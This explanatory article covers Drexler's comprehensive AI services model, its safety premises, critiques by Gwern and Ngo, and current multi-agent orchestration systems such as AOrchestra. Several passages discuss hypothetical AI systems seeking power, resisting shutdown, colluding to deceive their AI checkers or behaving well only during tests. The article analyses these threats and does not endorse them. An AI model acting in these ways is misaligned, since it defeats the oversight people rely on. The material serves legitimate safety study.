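# AI services that build and reconfigure other AI services in the comprehensive AI services model

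## Background: AI services, agents and subagents

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of general artificial intelligence in which a growing collection of services provides the generality, so no single machine needs to have it. Each service performs a task for a client, and one of these tasks is developing new services. K. Eric Drexler set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

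The report began as Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions among people who worked on AI safety. He made only a modest effort to standardise the terminology afterwards. The word "agent" needs particular care because it refers both to the threat he argues against and to a class of useful products he expects people to build.

When Drexler surveyed the AI services of the time, he listed translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search. No language model could yet work through a long task by itself or hand parts of it to other models. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett points out that the report came out shortly before GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and that it leaves out foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers now adapt to almost any task. Barnett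 still thinks the core of the model may be right. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler with having expected, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services. Clark's praise is for the general direction and leaves open how well the details fit systems that Drexler had never seen.

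### The self-improving agent

The view that Drexler opposed goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1966 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers, above all Nick Bostrom in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, worked out what might go wrong if that machine were an agent with its own goals. Drexler calls such a machine an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, meaning one opaque system that pursues goals in the world and contains the machinery for its own improvement.

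Such an agent could be dangerous without having a malicious goal. Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give an agent reasons to keep itself running, guard its goals against change, become smarter, improve its technology and gather resources. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave an extreme example: even the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could lead a system to turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

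Drexler accepts that AI could speed up its own development, perhaps enormously, but denies that a self-modifying agent has to be central to the process. People do AI research by designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures, designing chips and testing products. These tasks are loosely connected, and none requires universal competence. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate these too. Progress on one then speeds up the others, and the technology as a whole improves without any one system rewriting itself. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler pointed to AI systems that already designed neural networks better than human specialists did. He argues that combining all this work in a single agent would save nothing, because drawing a boundary around a system does not simplify what is inside it.

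He also thinks that the agent picture comes largely from biology. Animals have to survive, and they learn from experience, so people expect any intelligent thing to do both. But intelligence can mean the ability to learn, as in a child, or the ability to perform, as in an expert. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing further from its work.

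These arguments concern the need and incentive to build AGI agents, and Drexler acknowledges that they do not rule such agents out. He says advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it. He also sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

Drexler intends the model as both a description and a prescription. It describes how developers already produce and combine AI applications, and how that practice could extend to systems far more capable than people. It also advises developers to keep to the practice deliberately, because he considers it safer than the alternative. Drexler calls the overlap fortunate, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the direction development is already taking. But developers might drop the practice, which would make the description outdated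 but not the advice. They might also keep to the practice in outline but lose the features that made it safe. Fitting the outline is not hard, since Drexler himself calls the model "extraordinarily flexible".

### Services and their clients

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a spacecraft design, or another program, as in ordinary software engineering, where one process requests work and another supplies it. Inside a self-driving car, for example, perception and planning are services to the car's other components. Providers can also be clients. Drexler expects complex services to use narrower ones, and he expects some providers to only coordinate others.

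An autonomous AI system might act without advancing the purposes of anyone outside it. Its actions would then not be services in this sense, and Drexler finds it more apt to speak of the system's goals.

Services also typically have limits, although sources differ on whether they must. In the London talk, Drexler described services as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The report treats bounded results, resources and times as typical of services. The short definition on LessWrong, an online forum, makes these bounds a requirement and contrasts an AI service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Under the report's looser wording, a task with no clear end can still be a service, though an unusual one, and how the missing limit affects the case for safety remains an open question.

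Drexler starts with a behaviour that somebody wants and asks what could supply it, whereas most people who worry about a complex system ask how it will behave. The answer to Drexler's question may well be an agent. When asked in London how to distinguish agents from services, he said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria, but it is also a service, because the passenger chooses the destination and the trip ends there.

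### Translation as the model case

Drexler's favourite example of a service that is not an agent is machine translation. Seen from outside, a translator is a mathematical function from one string of characters to another:

*f* : string → string

Text goes in, text in another language comes out, and the next request starts afresh.

Translating well takes a great deal of knowledge, such as some chemistry for a chemistry textbook or an understanding of human motives for a novel. Drexler saw early signs of such breadth in Google's translation systems of 2016, which learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. One of them, with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), handled twelve language pairs and came reasonably close to the best models built for a single pair. In its internal encodings, sentences with the same meaning clustered together regardless of source or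 target language, which suggests that the system represented meaning largely independently of any one language.

Drexler argues that an AI translator that knew nearly everything would not be dangerous, because its task ends with the text in front of it. Extra resources, or protection against a shutdown next week, would not help with the current translation, and planning for them would waste computation. If developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, he expects the optimisation to eliminate such planning. Because the task sets this limit, the system's knowledge can grow without weakening it. Developers don't need to write a formal definition of translation, since the training data, objective and resource limits define the task implicitly.

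The translation systems of 2016 are weak evidence for the claim about optimisation, since they had no capacity for strategy. Translation is also among the easiest cases, because the system only outputs text. Drexler thought many other tasks could follow the same pattern, even engineering a city's transport, but he called the range of such tasks an open question. He also warned that similar understanding, applied to unconstrained profit-seeking by autonomous corporations, could create enormous risks.

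### Models, scaffolds and subagents

Suppose that someone wants to translate a chemistry textbook today and hands the job to a system built on a language model.

A model is a program that takes in text and produces text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems, which add other components such as a user interface. How a model responds to its input depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs do well on examples or tasks. Developers then typically freeze the weights and put the model to use. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent restatement of his views, Drexler stresses this order and adds that a frozen model does not modify itself as it performs.

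Developers now train one general model at great expense and adapt it cheaply, so a single set of weights can serve many jobs. Barnett contrasts this with the 2019 report, which Barnett had taken to imply that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task, though Drexler may not have meant this, as Barnett allowed. In Barnett's invented figures, a developer spends $999 billion once on general ability and then $1 billion per task, instead of $1 trillion on each task.

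For the textbook, the adaptation may consist only of context, the text that the model receives with a request. The context holds the instructions, the current chapter and a record of the work so far. It can change at every step while the weights stay the same.

A model on its own can only produce output. To look up the accepted German name of a compound, for example, it writes a tool call, a request in a set format for another program to act. That program runs the search and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before taking its next step. The cycle repeats until the model delivers a final answer. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes how tool outputs become part of the later context, and how a system that compresses a long history to save room can lose a critical fact.

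The program that runs this cycle is the scaffold, also called the harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, uses the word for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than weights or model output, including the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every call to the model), the code that routes tool calls and the code that extracts the final answer. Scaffolds have become more important. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of work since 2022, researchers first looked for a system's capabilities in its weights, then in its prompts and context, and now increasingly in the infrastructure around the model.

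A model with a scaffold and tools can work as an agent in the current sense of the word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the term to AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over many uncertain steps and interact with its environment, with little to no human oversight. Its examples include creating files and delegating tasks to other agents. This class is much wider than Drexler's AGI agents. For example, a system that translates the textbook, saves the file and stops is an agent by the 2026 definition but may also be an ordinary service by Drexler's 2019 definition.

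An agent also may not behave as the model inside it would. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares models and agents on their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and finds reasons in each to doubt that a model's answers to questions show what an agent built on it will do. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary and leaves the question open.

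An agent can also act as an orchestrator, a running model that splits a task, starts other model runs to handle the parts and combines their results. Each of those runs is a subagent, with its own instruction, context and tools. For the textbook, an orchestrator might start one subagent per chapter and another to keep the names of compounds consistent throughout. In run-time composition, a model creates and connects subagents during the task they serve, instead of using an arrangement an engineer designed beforehand.

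Drexler now writes that orchestration has become central to AI and that events fit the logic of his framework. Whether they do in the case of run-time composition depends on two questions. The first is whether Drexler's 2019 model already describes an AI system that composes subagents in the middle of a job. The second is whether his reasons for expecting services to be safe apply to a subagent that such a system set up a minute ago, with no engineer involved, to translate chapter nine. Those reasons depend on how developers build, limit and check services, and they rest on five premises (separation, stability, bounds, examination and diversity).

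## The service of developing new services, and why it was expected to be safe

A fixed set of services, however large, would leave some tasks uncovered, so Drexler's model gets its generality from one service, the development of new services. He treats general intelligence as equivalent to an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In people, the same brain holds both that ability and the capabilities it produces, so learning to program seems different from programming a machine. Drexler sees no need for this distinction in computer systems, where developing a capability means implementing a system that has it. The system that does the implementing can remain unchanged.

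### From a request to a deployed service

Suppose a publisher wants chemistry textbooks in German and no existing service does the job well. Some of the development tasks on Drexler's list come before design. One is modelling human concerns, which means predicting what people would approve of or object to. He imagines a machine-learning system that learns this from news, fiction, court records, advice columns and many other sources. It could supply requirements the publisher had not thought to mention, such as keeping every safety warning intact.

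Other services interpret the request, propose ways to meet it and ask about anything unclear, such as whether the publisher wants the exercises translated too, or whether the system may correct a mistake in the original. The answers define what the new service should do and help set its limits, which in Drexler's account cover its purpose, its scope of action, the resources it may use and the side effects people will tolerate.

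A developer, which may be a person or an AI system, then builds the service. It combines general-purpose components and training methods with parts from earlier projects, trains the result on data for the task, scores it and revises it. For the publisher, the data might be matching passages from chemistry books that exist in both languages, and a chemist who reads German might provide the score. After testing, the service goes into use. Monitoring services track its performance, others assess what users report, and the development service produces an upgrade, which is also tested. The stages overlap and repeat, so one reader's complaint can lead the developer to revisit how the task was defined.

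Drexler describes the capacity to develop services as a pool of functionality to which design services, optimisers, security specialists and critics all contribute, so no single program has to do all the work. Some of them have opposing roles, such as a red team that attacks a proposed system to find its weaknesses and a blue team that defends it. People can fill any role in the process, but as automation spreads, Drexler expects them to do less of the technical work and to focus more on describing tasks and judging results. He also expects systems to match tasks to existing services, so not every request will start a new project.

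### Automating the builders

Drexler argues in three steps that AI can take over the whole of this work, including the research behind it:

1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. Any task in AI research that nobody has automated yet is a human task.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up every task in AI research.

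The argument is valid, and its second step is close to a definition, so the conclusion depends on the first step. Drexler offers that step as a hypothesis and does not try to prove it. He is addressing people who already accept it, since they expect AI to overtake humans at everything. The argument does not depend on which tasks AI masters first or how quickly. The case for many separate services needs further reasons, because one enormous agent could in principle perform every research task.

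Drexler pointed to work from 2017 as evidence that the automation of AI research had begun. Researchers had automated the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts. Irwan Bello and colleagues had used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, to find better versions of the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Barret Zoph and colleagues had used it to find better network architectures. In each case people still had to define the space of possibilities for the program to search, and Drexler expected such work to depend on human insight for some time. He thought partial automation could still matter a great deal, because so much research consists of trying out combinations of slightly new ideas.

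AI systems that build other systems or explore new algorithms are themselves products of research and development. A builder can help produce its successor without rewriting itself, so version five can stay the same while it helps produce version six.

A translation service does not need to expand its own abilities, because a separate service develops it. That developer also needs a developer, and so on. Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite", meaning that the chain does not need a new kind of system at every level. Developers of AI systems are themselves AI systems, so existing development services can work on them too. For example, a service that searches for network architectures can improve a service that writes tests, and the improved tests can help to evaluate the next architecture searcher.

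A loop of services building services avoids the infinite regress, but it can continue indefinitely, perhaps producing a stronger builder on each pass. Drexler argues that this need not have open-ended effects, because optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The developer has a specified task to optimise for, a given allotment of machines and an acceptably short time, and none of this calls for open-ended action in the world. He applies the same reasoning to optimising the developer, and to the level above that.

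This doesn't show that the whole process is limited, because each pass round the loop can have a limit even if the number of passes has none. Drexler allows that improvement of the basic technology could be "open-ended, recursive, and fast". He considers that acceptable because basic research produces algorithms and tools, which need not act on the world. His reply also concerns how people *can* frame a development task, but somebody still has to frame it that way. Whoever or whatever decides to start the next pass also has a goal, which may or may not have limits.

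### The five premises

Automated development could be fast and still be dangerous. Drexler's reasons for expecting otherwise lie scattered across the report, and he never sets them out as one numbered argument. They amount to five premises:

1. Separation: the system that builds a service is distinct from the service it builds.
2. Stability: a service does not change as it works.
3. Bounds: each service has a task of limited scope and duration, and limited resources for doing it.
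4. Examination: people guide the development of a service and test it before they release it.
5. Diversity: services that differ from one another make competing proposals and check each other's work.

In Drexler's model, "stable systems build stable systems". An AGI agent contains the machinery for its own improvement, but Drexler's model puts that machinery in separate components with identifiable functions, as a safeguard against self-transformation. A translation service, for example, doesn't need its own machinery for developing AI, and without it the service cannot redesign itself in the middle of a job.

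Drexler thinks that developers will keep building and use apart for commercial reasons, whatever they think about safety. A development project can use far more data, computing power and time than any single job would justify, and it can pool the experience of many copies. By his figures, Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If *N* cars share what they record, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each bears 1/*N* of the cost of training. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. But Drexler also concedes that the two "levels can be collapsed". Somebody could connect a reinforcement-learning system to the internet and have it maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might then bet against a company's shares and crash a power grid to bring the price down.

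A system that kept learning after release might behave differently next month than it does today. A fixed release is more stable, and even a system trained by reinforcement learning works without rewards once training is over. A digital system's memory is also a distinct part of it, so developers can decide what to carry over from one job to the next and can restore an earlier state. Freezing the weights does not provide this control, since a system with frozen weights could still accumulate notes and use them to develop a plan.

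The premise about bounds best explains why a very capable service would have no reason to seek power. As Bostrom states it, his argument about self-preservation and acquiring resources applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. Drexler emphasizes this condition, which a translation service's goal does not meet.

Drexler adds that strong optimisation makes a system with a bounded task narrower. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers give up whatever does not help it race. He had argued that optimisation would remove unneeded planning from translators, and he extends this argument to AI systems in general. The objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and the developer must penalise both resource use and unintended effects. Developers can even charge a system more than the market price for computation, purely to remove unneeded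 abilities. Drexler expects this pressure to leave the components of a development system with no spare capacity for planning world domination.

Large projects seem to be a problem for this view. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer, which might steal resources, cover the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody would have reason to treat cancer research as one task. It consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, comparing proposals, allocating money and treating patients, and each of these can have its own limits. He says the same of coordinating services, which includes consulting users, selecting and configuring systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality.

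The argument from optimisation is weaker for planning than for translation. A system that designs spacecraft has to model the physical world, form plans and talk to people about them. Optimising for efficiency will not remove these abilities, because the task requires them, and Drexler admits that they match the standard description of a dangerous AI. He relies instead on dividing the work. One component discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into technical specifications, and others generate, simulate and score designs. None is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world. The safety of a planning service therefore depends on how its designers divide the work and what they ask of each part, and the pursuit of efficiency alone would not ensure that they divide it safely.

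Examination catches mistakes in development before they do harm. Drexler says that perhaps the most important advantage of separating development from use is that a stable product with a specific purpose can be tested extensively before release. Testing also reveals misunderstandings about what the client wanted. He doesn't think human guidance slows development, because finding out what people want is part of making something useful for them.

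Drexler worries that human involvement could slow research, and he responds by distinguishing three kinds of involvement. People who participate in a process perform some of its steps, and so can delay it. People who guide a process set its objectives and assess its results, and people who monitor it watch for danger and step in. Guidance and monitoring can take place outside the main loop of research, so they need not slow it down. Drexler makes this argument only for research on basic technology, such as algorithms and training methods, and not for developing applications that act on the world, which typically need much more human involvement. For these, he suggests ways to use less of people's attention. For example, a system could ask for advice only when it predicts that people will care about a choice but cannot predict whether they would approve, and every deployed copy could learn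 from each answer.

Using diverse systems is meant for cases where nobody can be sure that a given system is honest. A second system could check the first, but if both are far cleverer than people, they might collude. Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who meet repeatedly, can see what the others do, and know that all of them are in this position, especially if the deception can survive a few defectors. It becomes difficult when there are many actors with different histories and opposed objectives, when they act only once and mostly out of one another's sight, and when a single defector can expose the rest.

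Drexler argues that ordinary engineering practice already favours the second set of conditions. Developers get better answers by asking several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism. They can use fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems, and give each copy only the information its problem requires. In a suitable arrangement, adding more untrustworthy components could make the whole system more trustworthy. Drexler also considers an extreme case in which isolated superintelligences work out that others like themselves must exist and decide to cooperate with them. He says such systems would also work out that there are judges and competitors unlike themselves, and would see that deception was risky.

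His reply depends on the systems being really different from one another. Copies that share the same knowledge, objectives and way of making decisions may in effect be one actor, and Drexler himself makes this point against proposals to have AGI agents check one another. He also limits the argument about collusion to systems that answer questions, and assumes that developers can control what information those systems receive.

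### Which premises the argument depends on

Drexler does not rank these possible controls, and he cautions that he is not claiming any of them is necessary or sufficient. But imagining the model without each in turn shows that some matter more than others.

Most of the argument depends on the tasks being bounded. A system that maximises money could have fixed weights, come from a separate developer and pass a long series of tests, and still have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Testing might expose it, but a capable system with an open-ended goal may have a reason to behave well during tests. Drexler hopes to avoid this difficulty by testing components that have no such goals.

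Examination is nearly as important, because it gives people grounds for believing that the other premises hold. Developers may intend a service to have a bounded task, but training may have produced something else, and nobody would know without tests.

Stability matters mainly because a test of a system is poor evidence about that system once it has changed. The danger is therefore untested change. The argument still holds if someone tests the changed version before relying on it, as happens in an ordinary upgrade.

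Separating the system that builds a product from the system that uses it matters even if the product is fixed, bounded and well tested. In practice, the separation provides time for tests between building and use. It also protects the bounds, because a service that can commission other services can get around its own limits by commissioning one that lacks them. Its limits therefore mean little unless they also cover what it may build.

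Diversity is the premise whose importance changes most as AI advances. A variety of critics is a useful extra while people can check each component directly. Once the components produce work too complex for people to judge, people have to rely on AI critics to examine them, and the independence of those critics becomes essential.

Even if all five premises hold for every service, a system of services may behave in ways that no single service does. Drexler says that some configurations of stable, well-optimised components could show unexpected problematic behaviour, and that connected services might develop risky agent-like behaviour without anyone intending it. He expects developers to learn which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them, and he thinks this is easier than controlling a self-modifying agent. That comparison is plausible, but it does not show that any particular arrangement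 is safe. Drexler calls for further study of when such behaviour would emerge.

### Would integrated agents do better?

Separate services would be of limited use for safety if people abandoned them for something that worked better, as critics expected. Part of the debate concerned "tool AI", an idea that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed in 2011. A tool AI calculates and advises, and people decide what to do with the result. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which shows a good route and leaves the driving to the user.

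The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI systems that act for themselves will beat such tools on two counts. One is economic. When machines speed up most of a process, the human steps come to dominate the time it takes. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the size of the effect. If the human step takes a share *h* of the original time, and the machine steps become *s* times faster, then

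overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

In Gwern's example, a person who oversees a trading algorithm accounts for half of the delay in each decision, so *h* is 0.5. However fast the machine becomes, the whole process can at most double in speed. A competitor who removes the person doesn't face this limit. People may also stop adding value. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, wins came increasingly from exploiting the opposing human's errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

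Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions improves learning. A system that can decide which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to consult an outside source will learn more than one that can't make these choices. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never occurred in the human games. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can match any tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except report its answer, and that it can do better where actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

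*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by considering planning. If someone asks an AI tool for the best plan using the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most powerful of them. The best plan may then be to let the AI act.

These arguments are strong against the proposal that AI should only give advice, but weaker against Drexler, who expects people to build useful agents such as self-driving cars. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". He denies only that general AI requires a single self-modifying agent.

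Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly. Gwern's examples of useful actions include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others, and the automated search for network designs. Gwern and Drexler cite some of the same papers, including the 2017 work by Bello and by Zoph, but Gwern takes them as evidence for the value of agency, while Drexler takes them as evidence that people can automate development without a general agent. Gwern also imagines a company that lets customers upload data and a measure of how serious different errors are. A top-level network uses what it learned from earlier customers to design a network for each new one, and the finished network handles that customer's later requests. The top-level network is in effect a development service, separate from the products it builds. So Gwern's evidence supports giving AI systems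 more choices to make, at many levels, but it doesn't settle whether one system with one lasting goal should make them all.

Richard Ngo criticizes Drexler's model itself in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler. He argues that individual services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

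For the second half of the dilemma, Ngo points to tasks that do not divide neatly. While writing the comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it constantly and connect it to a wide range of background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo accepts that an AI system may well have parts, but the best parts may be ones that training discovers and no human can interpret. Requiring each part to perform a known task would then make the system less competitive. Dropping the requirement would make the model vacuous, because one could call each lobe of a human brain a "service" and the person would still pose all the usual dangers. Ngo also notes that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, a single system that can learn new tasks quickly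 would be more efficient.

Drexler replies to several of these points in his report, and one reply concerns the order of events. Any technology that could produce a self-improving agent would have less capable predecessors that could already speed up ordinary AI development. Developers would use these predecessors, and would then have little reason to turn a working development process into an opaque system. By the time anyone could build an AGI agent, AI services would already provide most of what it could offer. This is a good argument about incentives in general, but it does not cover someone who wants such an agent for its own sake or to gain an advantage over everyone else.

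Drexler doubts that training one undifferentiated system on everything would work well, because it is unclear what inputs, structure and objective would train the same system efficiently for conversation, driving and AI research. Separate components can learn their subjects more thoroughly. For example, children chase balls more often in playgrounds than on roads, so a car would do better with a model of human behaviour that had learned from both. Ngo was right about shared faculties, since a single general model now serves a huge range of tasks. But sharing weights does not mean sharing a goal. The same model can translate a chapter in one run and review computer code in another, with different instructions and no shared memory. Whether shared faculties lead to a single agent of the worrying kind remains in dispute.

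Drexler accepts that competition will push people to give AI direct control of fast, "tactical" decisions, such as those in high-frequency trading, an example similar to Gwern's. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options to people. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice, and that it may end up with one consolidated system whose goal is to maximise the value of the company's shares. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

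Ngo broadly accepts the prediction in the comprehensive AI services model that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses humans at nearly everything. Ngo also thinks a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified one. But Ngo expects unified agents to overtake the services eventually, and doubts that global coordination could stop people from building them.

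Ngo and Drexler disagree most sharply about what Ngo calls an overseer, a service similar to an orchestrator that combines other services to carry out whatever task comes along. Ngo grants that many services can be short-sighted and bounded, but finds it much harder to believe that the overseer could be. It would need a broad understanding of the world, an ability to plan, and enough time to carry out complicated plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them, even if each of those services was harmless. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could perform as well as an undivided one, and in 2019 there was no working example of either to compare.

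## How a language model composes subagents during a task

Several systems comparable to Ngo's overseer now exist, and an invented job shows how they work.

Suppose a new law will require companies to pay small suppliers within thirty days of an invoice. A company has forty supplier contracts, and its lawyer asks an AI system to find every contract that breaks the rule and name the clause that needs to change.

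### One run, from request to answer

Before the request, the system has two general language models with frozen weights (one large, one small and cheap), a scaffold and some tools. The tools can read files, search a legal database, run code, send email and start subagents. Engineers have written the standing instructions and limited the number of steps. Nobody has written a contract reader or decided how to divide forty contracts.

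The large model acts as orchestrator. It reads the law, lists the files and opens two contracts to see what they look like. Reading all forty itself would fill much of its context, and models tend to make more mistakes as their context grows. It therefore plans eight readers with five contracts each, a legal checker to compare what they find with the law, and a reconciler to settle disagreements. For each subagent it writes an instruction and chooses the context, tools and model:

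| Subagent | Instruction | Context | Tools | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight readers | Find the payment period, the event that starts it and the supplier's size, and quote the clauses | Five contracts each | Read files | Small |
| Legal checker | Decide whether each clause complies, and give reasons | The law and the quoted clauses | Read files, search the legal database | Large |
| Reconciler | Resolve conflicts and write one list of contracts to change | All the reports | Read files | Large |

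The eight readers start together and cannot see one another's work. Each returns a short report, so the orchestrator does not have to process everything they read. None of the subagents gets the email tool, because the job does not require it.

The orchestrator then changes its plan based on the reports. The third reader found that two of its contracts refer to later amendments, which are in another folder, so the orchestrator restarts that reader with the amendments in its context. Some payment periods run from the invoice and others from the end of the month, so the orchestrator also writes a twenty-line script that converts each one to the longest possible wait in days.

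The legal checker passes one contract because the clause says "thirty days". The script calculates sixty days because those thirty days begin at the end of the month. The reconciler rereads the clause, accepts the script's figure and adds the contract to the list. The orchestrator checks that the results cover all forty contracts and sends the lawyer the answer.

In this run, the model chose how to divide the task, which roles to use and the order of work. Existing systems differ in how many of these choices their developers leave to the model.

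### Subagents with a role set in advance

Anthropic built an early commercial version for research questions. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents that search at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* also describes a subagent for citations. The developers therefore chose the types of work, searching and citing, while the model decided how to divide each question.

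According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed, while the multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and succeeded.

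Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports, citing Anthropic, that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many as a chat. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects greater token use as well as better organisation. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

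### AOrchestra: four fields to fill in

AOrchestra leaves the role of each subagent open until the moment it starts. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, define an agent as a tuple, an ordered set of four items:

Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*)

*I* is the instruction, including what counts as success. *C* is the context, *T* is the set of tools, and *M* is the model. The contracts table above has the same four fields. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models orchestrate, defines an agent swarm with nearly the same list, which suggests that the form is becoming standard.

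The orchestrator has only two actions. Delegate(Φ) starts a subagent with the chosen fields, and Finish(*y*) ends the run with the answer *y*. The orchestrator cannot open a file or run a search itself, so in the contracts job it would need a subagent even to write the script. When a subagent stops, it returns a summary, any files it produced and any error messages. A separate model reviews the record of the subagent's work and lists what it completed and what remains. The orchestrator reads this and chooses its next action.

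Developers still set much of the process in advance. Ruan and colleagues wrote a different orchestrator prompt for each benchmark, supplied the lists of tools and models, and allowed ten attempts per task with at most fifty steps per subagent. The subagents also run one at a time. Eight readers, a checker and a reconciler would use all ten attempts, so the orchestrator could not send the third reader back for the amendments.

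One recorded run, which cost $3.06, shows how the orchestrator revises its instructions. The question was how many figures in a set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals, shown at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in 2015, have a visible hand. The orchestrator first gave a subagent catalogue numbers from memory, but these belonged to unrelated drawings. Its next instruction gave different numbers and warned against the first set. The fifth subagent ran out of time but found that the snake's hands were inside its sleeves, and the orchestrator passed this on to the sixth. By the seventh attempt its tentative answer was eleven, and it ordered further checks before giving that answer on the tenth.

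Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, which calls for research and the use of tools. They also used 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 100 software repairs from SWE-Bench-Verified. They compared it with ReAct, a simple loop in which one agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and with two established agent programs, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model throughout, the systems solved these percentages of tasks on the first try:

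| System | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra | 80.00 | 52.86 | 82.00 |
| ReAct | 49.09 | 28.57 | 64.00 |
| OpenHands | 66.06 | 31.43 | 48.00 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.18 | 34.29 | 56.00 |

These differences are large but depend on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the work, mini-SWE-agent solved 84% of the software repairs and AOrchestra solved 76%. The summary figures are also unreliable, since the paper gives the average improvement with Gemini as 16.28% in one place and 22.13% in another.

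AOrchestra also cost more, averaging 79 cents per GAIA question with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 7 cents for ReAct. Extra tries alone do not explain the gain in accuracy, because ReAct found the right answer in at least one of three tries on only 66.06% of the questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the subagent model, AOrchestra answered 67.87% of the questions correctly at 14 cents each, while ReAct with the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 53.93% correctly at 19 cents each.

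It is less clear how much the freedom to design subagents contributed. In the main comparison, each configuration offered only one subagent model, so the orchestrator could not choose *M*. The published prompts for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench contain no request to choose tools either. On those two benchmarks, the orchestrator varied only the instruction and the context.

A smaller experiment on 50 GAIA questions compared ways of choosing the context given to subagents. The system answered 46 questions correctly when the orchestrator selected the context, and 42 when subagents received either no context or the orchestrator's entire history. These totals are based on the scores for each difficulty level, and the averages printed beside those scores differ slightly. Selecting the context seems to help, but a difference of four questions is modest evidence.

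### Writing a program that starts the subagents

An AOrchestra orchestrator has to write out every delegation, which is practical for eight document-reading subagents but not for eight thousand. A model that can write code can instead call a subagent inside a loop, so a few lines can start one for each document.

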